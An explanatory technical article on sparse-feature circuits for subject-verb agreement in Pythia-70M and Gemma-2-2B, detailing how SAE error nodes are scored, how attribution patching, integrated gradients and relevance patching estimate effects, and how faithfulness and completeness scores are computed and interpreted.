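# Error nodes and faithfulness in sparse-feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

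## What is a feature circuit for subject-verb agreement, and why does it contain error nodes?

Subject-verb agreement is the grammatical rule that an English verb's form depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, as in "the teacher is" and "the teachers are". Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, mostly follow this rule, although nobody programs it into them. One way to explain how they do this is a feature circuit, a graph of the parts inside a model that affect its choice between the two verb forms, with the connections between those parts. Most of the parts are features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that a person can often describe in a few words, such as "plural noun". The others are error nodes, which hold the activity that the features do not reproduce and come with no description.

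*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and tried it on agreement in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Pythia-70M has six layers and belongs to a suite that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released for research (*Pythia*, 2023). Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and comes from Google DeepMind (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

### The agreement task

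The test sentences go back to *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), which used templates and a fixed vocabulary to generate sentence beginnings in six syntactic structures, with 300 prompts each. It used templates rather than real text because a model may have seen a particular noun and verb together in training and could then get the verb form right without any grammar. Each prompt also had a counterpart with the number of the subject swapped, such as "authors" for "author".

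Marks and colleagues adapted this data into contrastive pairs, each made of two sentence beginnings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They used four of the structures and left out the two that put adverbs between subject and verb. The table gives one of their examples for each structure they used, with the partner produced by switching the subject's number.

| Structure | Example | Partner | Verb forms |
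|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

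In the simple structure and within a relative clause, the subject is the last word before the verb. The other two structures are harder. After "The athlete that the managers like", the correct verb is "does" because the subject is "athlete", but the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. Finlayson and colleagues call such a noun an attractor, and found that attractors weaken the preference for the correct verb form in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Distance alone matters less. Placing two adverbs between the subject and verb had little effect, even though they add as many words as a prepositional phrase. They also found that GPT-2 uses one mechanism only when the subject and verb are adjacent and a different one otherwise, which is a good reason to test both kinds of sentence.

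For every pair, Marks and colleagues compute the difference in log probability between the two verb forms, the agreement margin. On "The teacher", with "The teachers" as its partner, it is

m = log P("are") − log P("is").

The verb form that fits the partner comes first in the subtraction, so the margin is negative when the model gets the grammar right and rises when something inside the model pushes it towards the incorrect form.

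### From neurons to features

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token without its context, and each layer adds its output. This sum is called the residual stream, and layers can pass information to each other only through it.

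Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. In "The athlete that the managers like", the number of the subject first appears at the second token, and the model predicts the verb at the sixth, so attention has to carry the number across. Researchers studying agreement can therefore examine three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both.

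The vector at a site is called an activation, and Marks and colleagues call each of its coordinates a neuron, whichever site it comes from. A researcher can find a circuit of neurons for agreement, but will have trouble saying what any node in it stands for, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes as a model spreading each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

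Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the smearing. An SAE is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation x at one site and one token,

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each feature is a unit vector vᵢ. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i at this token; it is never negative, and it is zero for most features. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the terms fᵢ(x)vᵢ plus a constant vector b. The SAE error ε(x) is the difference x − x̂, a vector with the same dimension as x.

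For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained their own SAEs following the recipe in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), with 64 features per activation coordinate, or 32,768 per site. For Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs with 16,384 features from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Crowdworkers rated the Pythia features much easier to interpret than neurons, though these ratings were not specific to agreement.

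### Why some error always remains

An SAE with thousands more directions than the activation has coordinates could, in principle, reproduce the activation almost perfectly. Training does not ask for that. The SAEs for Gemma minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀,

where the first term is the squared length of the error and ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of features active at the token. The constant λ works as a price per feature. Switching on one more feature pays only if it shortens the squared error by more than λ, and any detail worth less than that stays in ε(x). The Pythia SAEs pay a price on the summed strength of the features instead of their number, with λ = 0.1, but the bargain is of the same kind. The network that picks the features adds something too: it is a single linear map with a cut-off, so it does not search for the best combination for each activation.

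Setting λ to zero would shrink the error, but so many features would be active at each token that their sum would be no easier to read than the neurons. Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs for each site with different values of λ. Marks and colleagues used the ones with close to 100 active features per token, as does Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. A different choice would have changed the size of the error, so the amount in the error nodes depends partly on how sparse the researchers want the description to be.

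### How the error becomes a node

Marks and colleagues keep ε(x) in the circuit, although researchers could build one from the features alone. While the model runs, they use the SAE to compute the features and the error at a site, then replace x with the full right-hand side of the equation above. Since ε(x) is defined as the difference between x and its reconstruction, the right-hand side equals x, so the later layers receive the same input as before and the model's output is unchanged.

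The step does change the variables in the computation, replacing the single vector at the site with thousands of feature activations and one error vector. A researcher can change any of these separately and see how the verb is affected. An error node is the SAE error at one site and one token position, treated as a single unit. Because ε(x) is computed from x, a change in an earlier layer can alter the error just as it can alter the features.

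If the error were left out, later layers would receive x̂ instead of x, an input that the original model never produced. Lieberum and colleagues measured the damage as the increase in the language model's prediction loss when they replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction. The loss rose more for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, even though SAEs at all three sites fail to reproduce roughly the same share of the activation. They conjecture that this is because an attention or MLP output is only a small part of the running sum in the residual stream, while an error in the sum itself reaches everything downstream.

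Errors at many sites can compound. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP outputs in an 18-layer model with sparse reconstructions from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts MLP outputs from MLP inputs. Even with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because they kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. When they added back the errors for a given prompt and froze the attention patterns, the outputs matched exactly.

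A circuit that leaves out the errors thus describes a different model, which may handle agreement worse or in another way. Putting the errors back solves this problem, because the features and errors together account for everything the model does. A smaller problem remains, since the part relevant to agreement may be in the errors rather than the features.

### Nodes, edges and the circuit

A node is one feature or one SAE error at one site and one token position. The same feature at the second and sixth tokens counts as two nodes, because each position in a templated sentence has its own role. Pythia-70M has 19 sites per token (the embedding and three in each layer), which gives about 620,000 possible feature nodes and 19 error nodes per token. Gemma-2-2B has 78 sites per token, which gives about 1.3 million possible feature nodes and 78 error nodes. Only a small fraction of these nodes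 can matter for the verb.

To find that part, Marks and colleagues use the indirect effect, which Finlayson and colleagues had earlier applied to neurons. Take a sentence s and its partner s′. Run the model on s, but set node a to the value that it has on s′, and let everything after it proceed as usual. The indirect effect is the resulting change in the agreement margin:

IE = m(s | do(a = a(s′))) − m(s).

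The "do" means that the researcher sets the value. For example, after "The teacher" a model might give "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02, so the margin is −2.3 in natural logarithms. If the researcher then sets a feature for plural nouns to its value on "The teachers", and "are" rises to 0.04 while "is" stays at 0.20, the margin becomes −1.6. The feature's indirect effect is the increase in the margin, 0.7. The procedure for an error node is the same, except that the researcher replaces a whole vector instead of a single value.

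Swapping each of a million nodes separately would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. They average the estimates over the dataset and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a chosen threshold in absolute value. Error nodes have to pass the same test as features, so one appears in the circuit only when the estimates indicate that swapping it changes the choice of verb.

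An edge connects an earlier node to a later one. Its weight is how much the earlier node affects the margin through its direct influence on the later one, with the nodes between them fixed at their original values. The circuit consists of the nodes above the node threshold and the edges above a separate edge threshold.

Testing how good a circuit is requires a way to switch off the rest of the model. Marks and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces the value of every node outside the circuit with its average over the dataset, taken separately for each token position. If a feature is strong on plural subjects and absent on singular ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of both, its average is half its usual plural strength. Mean ablation gives the feature this same value in every sentence, so it no longer carries any information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Unlike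 setting nodes to zero, mean ablation preserves what all the sentences have in common, such as the presence of a noun at this position. Error nodes are averaged in the same way, and their averages are also vectors. The faithfulness and completeness scores are both computed using mean ablation.

### One node, but a whole vector

An error node can carry far more information than a feature node, although each counts as one node and is drawn as one shape, a triangle for an error and a rectangle for a feature. A feature node is a single number that multiplies a fixed direction. An error node is a vector, which in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers at every site. In Gemma-2-2B it has 2,304 numbers on the residual stream and the MLP outputs, and 2,048 for attention. The attention figure differs because the SAEs there read the joined outputs of eight heads, with 256 numbers each, before the layer's last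 projection.

When nodes outside the circuit are fixed at their averages, each feature inside it lets one number vary from sentence to sentence. An error node lets a whole vector vary in any direction, and that vector has 512 or 2,304 numbers, depending on the model. Whether the subject is singular or plural is a binary fact that could be encoded in a small part of that vector. In Pythia-70M, a circuit of neurons would need 512 nodes to let as much vary at one site and one token.

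So a circuit of a hundred nodes that includes error nodes is not fifteen times as compact as one of 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues call error nodes "high-dimensional and coarse-grained" and consider it unfair to compare them with neurons. For that reason they also score their circuits with all the error nodes removed, and again with only those on the attention and MLP outputs removed.

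## How does an error node get its score and its edges?

An error node's score, like a feature's, is a gradient-based estimate of the node's indirect effect. Computing the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, however many nodes there are.

### From gradient to score

For a contrastive pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues proceed in four steps:

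1. Run the model on both sentences and store the value of every feature and every SAE error at each site and token.
2. Compute the agreement margin m on the first sentence and backpropagate it, that is, work backwards through the model with the chain rule. This gives each node a gradient, the rate at which m changes as the node changes.
3. Multiply each node's gradient by the difference between its two stored values.
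4. Average the products over all pairs and apply the node threshold.

Researchers call the estimate from the first three steps attribution patching. For a node a, a sentence s and its partner s′, it is

score(a) = ∇ₐm · (a(s′) − a(s)),

where ∇ₐm is the gradient on s. The formula treats the margin as a straight line: it assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the partner's value.

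For a feature, both factors are single numbers. For an error node they are vectors, and the product is a dot product over all dimensions:

score(ε) = Σⱼ (∂m/∂εⱼ) · (εⱼ(s′) − εⱼ(s)).

The circuit keeps only the total of this sum, not its terms. The attribution-patching scores of all the features and the error at a site add up to ∇ₓm · (x(s′) − x(s)), the score of the whole activation. The SAE therefore doesn't change that score, only how it is divided between the features and the error.

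Marks and colleagues chose the node thresholds for their annotated circuits by hand, to keep the number of nodes they had to label manageable. They used 0.1 or 0.2 for Pythia-70M, depending on the sentence structure, and mostly 0.5 for Gemma-2-2B. Since the margin is a difference of log probabilities, a score of 0.1 means swapping the node multiplies the ratio between the two verb forms' probabilities by about 1.1.

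### A small error with a large effect

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates and the dictionary has a single feature, v = (1, 0). The activation is (1, 0.4) on the first sentence and (3, 1.0) on its partner. The feature can represent only the first coordinate, so its value goes from 1 to 3, while the error goes from (0, 0.4) to (0, 1.0). The gradient of m at this site is (0.5, 1.0).

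| Node | Change | Gradient | Score | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.00 |
| Error | (0, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The error contributes 0.6 of the total score of 1.6, or 37.5% of the estimated effect, but only 0.36 of the total squared change of 4.36, or 8.3%. Part of this gap comes from squaring, which reduces the smaller change's share of the total. If the margin were equally sensitive to both coordinates, the error's change of 0.6 against the feature's 2 would give it 23% of the effect. The rest of the gap comes from the gradient, which is twice as steep along the second coordinate.

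SAE training doesn't prevent this, because the penalty on the error ignores its direction. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M leave between 1% and 17% of the variance unexplained, depending on the site. These figures come from general text and don't limit the error's share of the agreement effect, which could be much larger or close to zero. The error in the example would score zero if the gradient were (0.5, 0). In the preprint of their paper, Marks and colleagues note that error nodes generally had a smaller share of the effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and they suggest using this share to measure SAE quality.

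### Two repairs to the backward pass

The natural way to compute the error is to subtract the reconstruction x̂ from the activation, but each feature then affects the later layers by two routes, through the reconstruction and through the error. Raising the feature in the example by 1 adds (1, 0) to the reconstruction and subtracts (1, 0) from the error, so their sum stays the same. The software that computes gradients follows both routes, so it gives this feature and every other feature a gradient of zero.

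Marks and colleagues solve this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant during the backward pass:

x_out = x̂ + stopgrad(x_in − x̂).

x_in is the activation that the earlier layers produce, and x_out is the numerically equal copy that the later layers receive. With the error held constant, the feature in the example gets its correct gradient of 0.5.

Nodes in earlier layers affect the verb partly through the error, but the stop-gradient blocks the gradient along this path. In the example, the earlier layers would receive a gradient of (0.5, 0) instead of (0.5, 1.0). Marks and colleagues therefore add a pass-through gradient, which overwrites the gradient at x_in with the gradient at x_out during the backward pass. The result is exact because x_in and x_out are always equal.

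As a result, the score of an early feature for plural nouns includes its whole effect on the verb, even the part that passes through error nodes in later layers. An interpretable feature can therefore have a high score even when parts of its later route to the verb are not interpretable.

Other implementations compute the same node gradients differently. By the chain rule, the gradient for a feature is ∇ₓm · vᵢ, and for the error it is ∇ₓm. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) computes its feature and error-node gradients by hand instead of having the software trace them. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) feeds x + x̂ − stopgrad(x̂) to the later layers, which also equals x and lets the gradient reach the features.

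### Edges into an error node

Marks and colleagues estimate the weight of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d as

weight(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u(s′) − u(s)).

From right to left, the factors are the change in u between the two sentences, the rate at which d changes with u, and the rate at which m changes with d. In the middle factor, stop-gradients hold all the nodes between u and d constant.

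If d is an error node, the middle factor has one row for each dimension of the error. Computing the rows one at a time would take 512 backward passes for a single error node in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. They first backpropagate the margin to get the vector g = ∇_d m, and hold it constant. The dot product g · d is then a single number, and one further backward pass from it gives the product they need, because

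g ∇_u d = ∇_u (g · d).

Suppose an earlier feature rises by 2 between the sentences, and each unit of it adds (0, 0.3) to the error in the worked example. With g = (0.5, 1.0), the product g · d rises by 0.3 per unit, so the edge has a weight of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This equals the error node's entire score, so the error's effect on the verb comes from this one feature. Edges can therefore show where an error node gets its information, even though nobody can say what the error represents.

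Edge weights are also based on a linear estimate, and its accuracy depends on the type of SAE. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M to zero and compared the predicted changes in the layer-4 features with the actual ones. The median error was 7.5% of the size of the actual change for ReLU SAEs, the type that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia, and 74% to 79% for TopK SAEs. In a ReLU SAE, a feature's activation grows smoothly from zero. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature's activation can jump to or from zero.

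The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B also have jumps, since each feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Li did not test this type of SAE, but the edges in the Gemma circuits may well be less accurate than those in the Pythia circuits.

### How accurate are the scores?

Marks and colleagues compared the estimated effects of features and errors with their exact effects on 30 inputs containing a relative clause. Attribution patching was accurate at most sites but underestimated effects in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeats an explanation by Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching. Residual stream activations are large, and the normalisation that later layers apply to them is far from linear. The layer-0 MLP, at least in the smallest GPT-2, works like an extension of the embedding, and linear estimates there can be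 unstable.

More generally, the straight-line assumption fails when the margin curves between the two values of a node. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of this curvature comes from the network after the node and cannot be predicted from the node itself. In one case, attribution patching underestimated the effect of an attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, so a threshold could easily have excluded it.

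The underestimates have a simple cause when the margin is flat near the node's original value and changes only further along, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. A gradient measured at the flat part is close to zero, even if the full swap has a large effect. Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use 10:

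score(a) = (1/10) Σₖ ∇ₐm(aₖ) · (a(s′) − a(s)), with aₖ = (k/10) a(s) + (1 − k/10) a(s′) and k = 0, …, 9.

Suppose a node's value rises by 1 from the original to the partner, and its gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the way. The exact effect is 0.5. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at the original value, so it gives 0, while the formula with 10 points gives 0.55.

This accuracy takes a lot of compute. One backward pass can cover many nodes only if none of them depends on another, so the method has to work through the model in stages. That means at least 130 backward passes for Pythia-70M and 780 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with one for attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a variant that needs less compute because it moves the inputs, rather than the nodes, from one sentence to the other and scores all components at once.

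In the test on 30 inputs, integrated gradients were much more accurate at the sites where attribution patching had failed, so Marks and colleagues used them to find their circuits. Results for other tasks are more mixed. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five attention heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients reduced this error from 16.5% to 6.6% on completing a sentence with the right name, but only from 51.7% to 40.6% on recalling facts. These figures are for attention heads and cannot be applied to error nodes, but they are a reason not to assume that 10 steps will always give accurate estimates.

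Averaging over many sentence pairs may not remove attribution patching's errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the error for a given component often has the same sign across prompts, so averaging does not cancel it. Correcting the averages with exact measurements from other prompts worked well for factual recall but brought no clear gain for subject-verb agreement, one of their three tasks. They studied attention heads and MLP neurons and left sparse features for future work.

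### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced, aims for the accuracy of integrated gradients at the price of attribution patching. It keeps the difference between the two stored values but multiplies it by a different coefficient:

score(a) = ρₐ · (a(s′) − a(s)).

The coefficient ρₐ comes from a single backward pass that replaces the usual rules with those of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. In this pass, RelP treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation, and part of each activation function as constants, although they depend on the input. Where the model multiplies two signals together, RelP assigns half the credit to each. For an error node, ρₐ is a vector and the score is a dot product, as before.

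RelP's rule for the activation function GELU shows why this can help. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. If x goes from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.0. The gradient at −1 is −0.08, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.17. RelP holds the factor constant at Φ(−1) = 0.16 and predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact effects on 100 prompts of the name-completion task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients.

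With RelP, researchers must choose suitable rules for each model architecture, and they cannot make the estimate more exact by adding steps, as they can with integrated gradients. The test on prompts also covered whole attention and MLP outputs and the residual stream, so it does not show how well RelP estimates the effect of an error node by itself.

### Negative scores and cancellation

A positive score means swapping in the node's value from the partner sentence pushes the model towards the verb form that fits the partner, so the node helps with agreement. A negative score means the node's own value favours the wrong form. The sign does not depend on which sentence of the pair comes first, because reversing the sentences also reverses the verb forms in the margin. Marks and colleagues colour helpful nodes blue and counterproductive ones red. Both kinds stay in the circuit because the threshold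 applies to the score's absolute value.

Negative scores make the error's share of the effect harder to interpret. If the gradient in the worked example were (0.5, −1.0), the feature would still score 1.0, but the error would score −0.6. The total would be 0.4, so the error's share would be −150%. Using absolute values brings the share back to 37.5%, but the shares are then no longer fractions of the net effect on the verb.

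Scores can also cancel inside an error node. Suppose one part of the error contributes 0.5 and another −0.45. The node's score is 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 excludes it. If the SAE had learned these two parts as features, both would be in the circuit. The score of 0.05 is a fair estimate for the error as a whole, but an error with a low score may still contain something relevant to the verb. Averaging over pairs can hide effects in the same way if a node helps on some pairs and harms on others.

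The scores of features and errors at the same site can also cancel, especially in SAEs whose feature activations jump at a threshold. For example, a feature with direction v = (1, 0) might stay at zero until the first coordinate passes 1. If the activation goes from (0.9, 0) to (1.1, 0), the feature jumps from 0 to 1.1 and the error drops from (0.9, 0) to zero. With a gradient of (0.5, 1.0), the feature scores 0.55 and the error −0.45, although the activation has barely moved and its total score is 0.10. The error's large negative score comes from the threshold and is not evidence about grammar.

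Li found such compensation in Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement, with TopK SAEs. After changing a feature at layer 3, Li inserted predicted values for the layer-4 features into the model but kept the layer-4 SAE error at its original value. A method that predicts the jumps in the features gave a mean error of 0.285 in the agreement margin. The standard linear method ignores the jumps and predicts the features much less accurately, but its mean error was only 0.146. Predicting no change at all gave 0.237. In the real model, the SAE error changes along with the features and offsets the excess from their jumps, but the test held the SAE error fixed. For the ReLU SAEs, the features that switched on or off contributed a change only 4.5% as large as the change in the activation, so this kind of cancellation is probably minor in the Pythia agreement circuits.

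## How are faithfulness and completeness calculated?

Faithfulness and completeness describe the circuit as a whole, whereas an attribution score estimates the effect of a single node while the rest of the model runs normally. To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the agreement margin remains. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit instead and keep the rest. Both measures come from running the ablated model, so they do not depend on gradient estimates.

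### Faithfulness

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model M as

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Each m is an average of the agreement margin over sentence pairs that they did not use to find the circuit:

- m(M) is the margin of the intact model.
- m(C) is the margin when every node outside C has its average value.
- m(∅) is the margin of the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value.

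They skip the first third of the circuit because nodes there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words. The margins are easier to read if the correct verb form comes first in the subtraction, because a model that gets the grammar right then has a positive margin. Reversing the order changes the sign of all three margins but leaves the ratio the same.

The fully ablated model is the zero point because it keeps general information about the task but none about the particular sentence. Its activations are the same for singular and plural subjects, so any preference for "is" over "are" is the same for every sentence. If the dataset has as many singular as plural subjects, this preference cancels out and m(∅) is zero. In an uneven dataset, the model can have a small positive margin because it favours the more common form. Subtracting m(∅) removes this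 margin from the scores of both the circuit and the intact model.

Suppose m(M) = 4.0, m(∅) = 0.2 and m(C) = 1.0. The faithfulness is

(1.0 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2) = 0.8 / 3.8 = 0.21.

Without the subtraction, the circuit would score 0.25, and an empty circuit would score 0.05.

Faithfulness is calculated from average margins, so a score of 0.21 does not mean that the circuit gets 21% of the verbs right. A margin of 4.0 makes the correct form about 55 times as likely as the incorrect one, and a margin of 1.0 makes it about 2.7 times as likely. A circuit with an average margin of 1.0 could still prefer the correct verb in most sentences, though much less strongly than the full model does.

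The zero point has to be measured with the same ablation as the circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a similar ratio on several tasks, including agreement, but they ablate with values from the partner sentence instead of averages. Their empty circuit therefore behaves like the model on the partner sentence and prefers the other verb form. If its margin is −4.0 and the full model's is 4.0, a circuit with no preference between the two forms scores (0 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.5.

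Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some nodes reduce the model's preference for the correct answer and ablating them helps. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a feature circuit in Pythia-70M, on sentences that are easy to misread at first. With more nodes in the circuit, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 attention heads that performed better alone than the intact model. A circuit that scores far above 1 therefore matches the model poorly, as does one that scores far below 1.

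### The completeness score

The completeness score applies the same formula to the complement of the circuit, M \ C, which contains every node except those in C:

completeness score(C) = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

If the complement in the example has a margin of 0.4, the score is (0.4 − 0.2) / 3.8 = 0.05. The model has lost 95% of its margin, although it still has the hundreds of thousands of nodes outside the circuit. The name is slightly confusing because the ideal score is 0, and a high completeness score means that the circuit is incomplete.

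The circuit in the example is therefore needed for agreement, but on its own it produces only about a fifth of the margin. If the circuit and its complement made separate, additive contributions, the two scores would sum to 1, but they sum to 0.26. The other 74% of the margin appears only when both are intact.

This happens easily when information passes through several stages. Suppose the subject's number passes through three stages on its way to the verb, and at each stage the circuit's nodes carry 60% of the signal and the other nodes carry 40%. The circuit alone passes on 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22% of the signal, and the complement alone passes on 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 6%. The remaining 72% takes mixed routes, which run through the circuit at one stage and outside it at another. Each ablation cuts all of these routes. If a circuit contains only features, any route that goes from a feature to an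 error node and back to a feature is a mixed route.

A low completeness score is also easier to get than a high faithfulness, because ablating a single node can block a path, while the path only works if the circuit includes every node on it. For example, everything that affects the verb passes through the residual stream after the last layer, at the token before the verb, so a circuit that contains only the nodes there has a completeness score of 0. Its faithfulness is also 0, because the ablated layers before it output the same average values for every sentence.

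### The older and stricter test

Completeness as a test for circuits goes back to Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and explained this behavior with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Their m is the difference between the two names' logits, which are the model's raw scores for each token.

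For them, faithfulness is a difference rather than a ratio:

|m(M) − m(C)|.

The ideal score is therefore 0, and the unit is logits. Their circuit scored 0.46 in a model with a margin of 3.56, so it fell short by 13%. The score is hard to interpret without the model's margin. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) similarly criticizes a published faithfulness score for lacking a reference point. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a circuit does worse or better than the model.

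Their completeness criterion involves every subset K of the circuit. Researchers remove K from both the circuit and the model, and the two should still behave alike:

|m(C \ K) − m(M \ K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C.

If K is empty, nothing is removed and the expression is Wang and colleagues' faithfulness, as Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. If K is the whole circuit, the expression becomes |m(∅) − m(M \ C)|, which is the numerator of the completeness score apart from its sign. Marks and colleagues thus test the two extreme cases, while Wang and colleagues' definition also covers every K in between.

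The cases in between can reveal a backup that the extremes miss. Suppose node a carries the subject's number to the end of the sentence, where node d turns it into a preference for one verb form. Node b carries the same information as a, and d can use either. The circuit contains a and d but not b:

| Removed | What is left of the circuit | Circuit's margin | What is left of the model | Model's margin |
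|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a, d | Full | a, b, d | Full |
| a and d | Nothing | None | b | None |
| a | d | None | b, d | Full |

The first two rows give a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, both perfect scores. Only the third row shows that something is missing from the circuit. If b is an error node, the circuit could have perfect scores and still leave out a second route that nobody can interpret.

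GPT-2 small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without these backup heads had a better faithfulness score than the full circuit (0.1 versus 0.46, where lower is better), but it failed the completeness test much more easily.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and one of 100 nodes has more than 10³⁰, so testing every subset is impractical. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and subsets from a greedy search, which adds one node at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. Their circuit did well on the first two kinds, but the greedy search found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. A good result on random subsets is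 therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

Hanna and colleagues did not test the completeness of their own circuits, partly because the test takes a lot of compute and partly because, they say, it is unclear how to choose sensible random ablations. Comparing a circuit with one that researchers found by hand would take less compute, but the manual circuit may itself be wrong. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also measure completeness by removing the whole circuit, because a small sample of subsets can be unreliable.

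The stricter test is also flawed, because a circuit can fail it by including too many nodes. Niels and Iván imagine a model in which one node does the whole task and two others output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit with the first node and only one of the other two gives wrong answers, so it counts as incomplete, and removing that extra node makes it complete. Their example uses zero ablation. Under mean ablation, ablating nodes with constant outputs would change nothing, but two nodes whose outputs vary and cancel would cause the same problem. A feature and the SAE error at its site can cancel in this way, so a circuit that keeps only the feature may do worse than one that keeps neither.

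### Redundant paths and jointly required paths

Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of gates at which paths combine. At an OR gate, either input is enough. At an AND gate, both are necessary. At an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. The table shows the scores of a circuit that contains only one of two paths, assuming that the whole agreement margin depends on a single gate and that the ADDER's inputs contribute equally.

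| Gate | Faithfulness | Completeness score | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | The circuit is enough, but so is the rest of the model |
| AND | 0 | 0 | The circuit is needed, but lacks a partner |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | The circuit contains half of the mechanism |

A circuit with both paths would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness at every gate. Either score can be misleading by itself. With an OR gate, a reader who sees only the perfect faithfulness score would not suspect a second path. With an AND gate, a reader who sees only the perfect completeness score might think that the circuit explains the behaviour, even though the circuit produces none of it.

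As a rough guide, a sum of the two scores well above 1 suggests redundancy, and a sum well below 1, like the 0.26 in the earlier example, suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model depend on each other. A sum of 1 is ambiguous. If half of the margin depends on an OR gate and half on an AND gate, a circuit with one input of each gets 0.5 on both measures, the same scores as in the ADDER case.

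The same reading applies if the circuit is all the features and the complement is all the error nodes. If both scores were near 1, either the features or the error nodes alone would be enough for agreement. If both were near 0, neither would be enough alone, and there would be no good way to say what percentage of the behaviour belongs to the error nodes.

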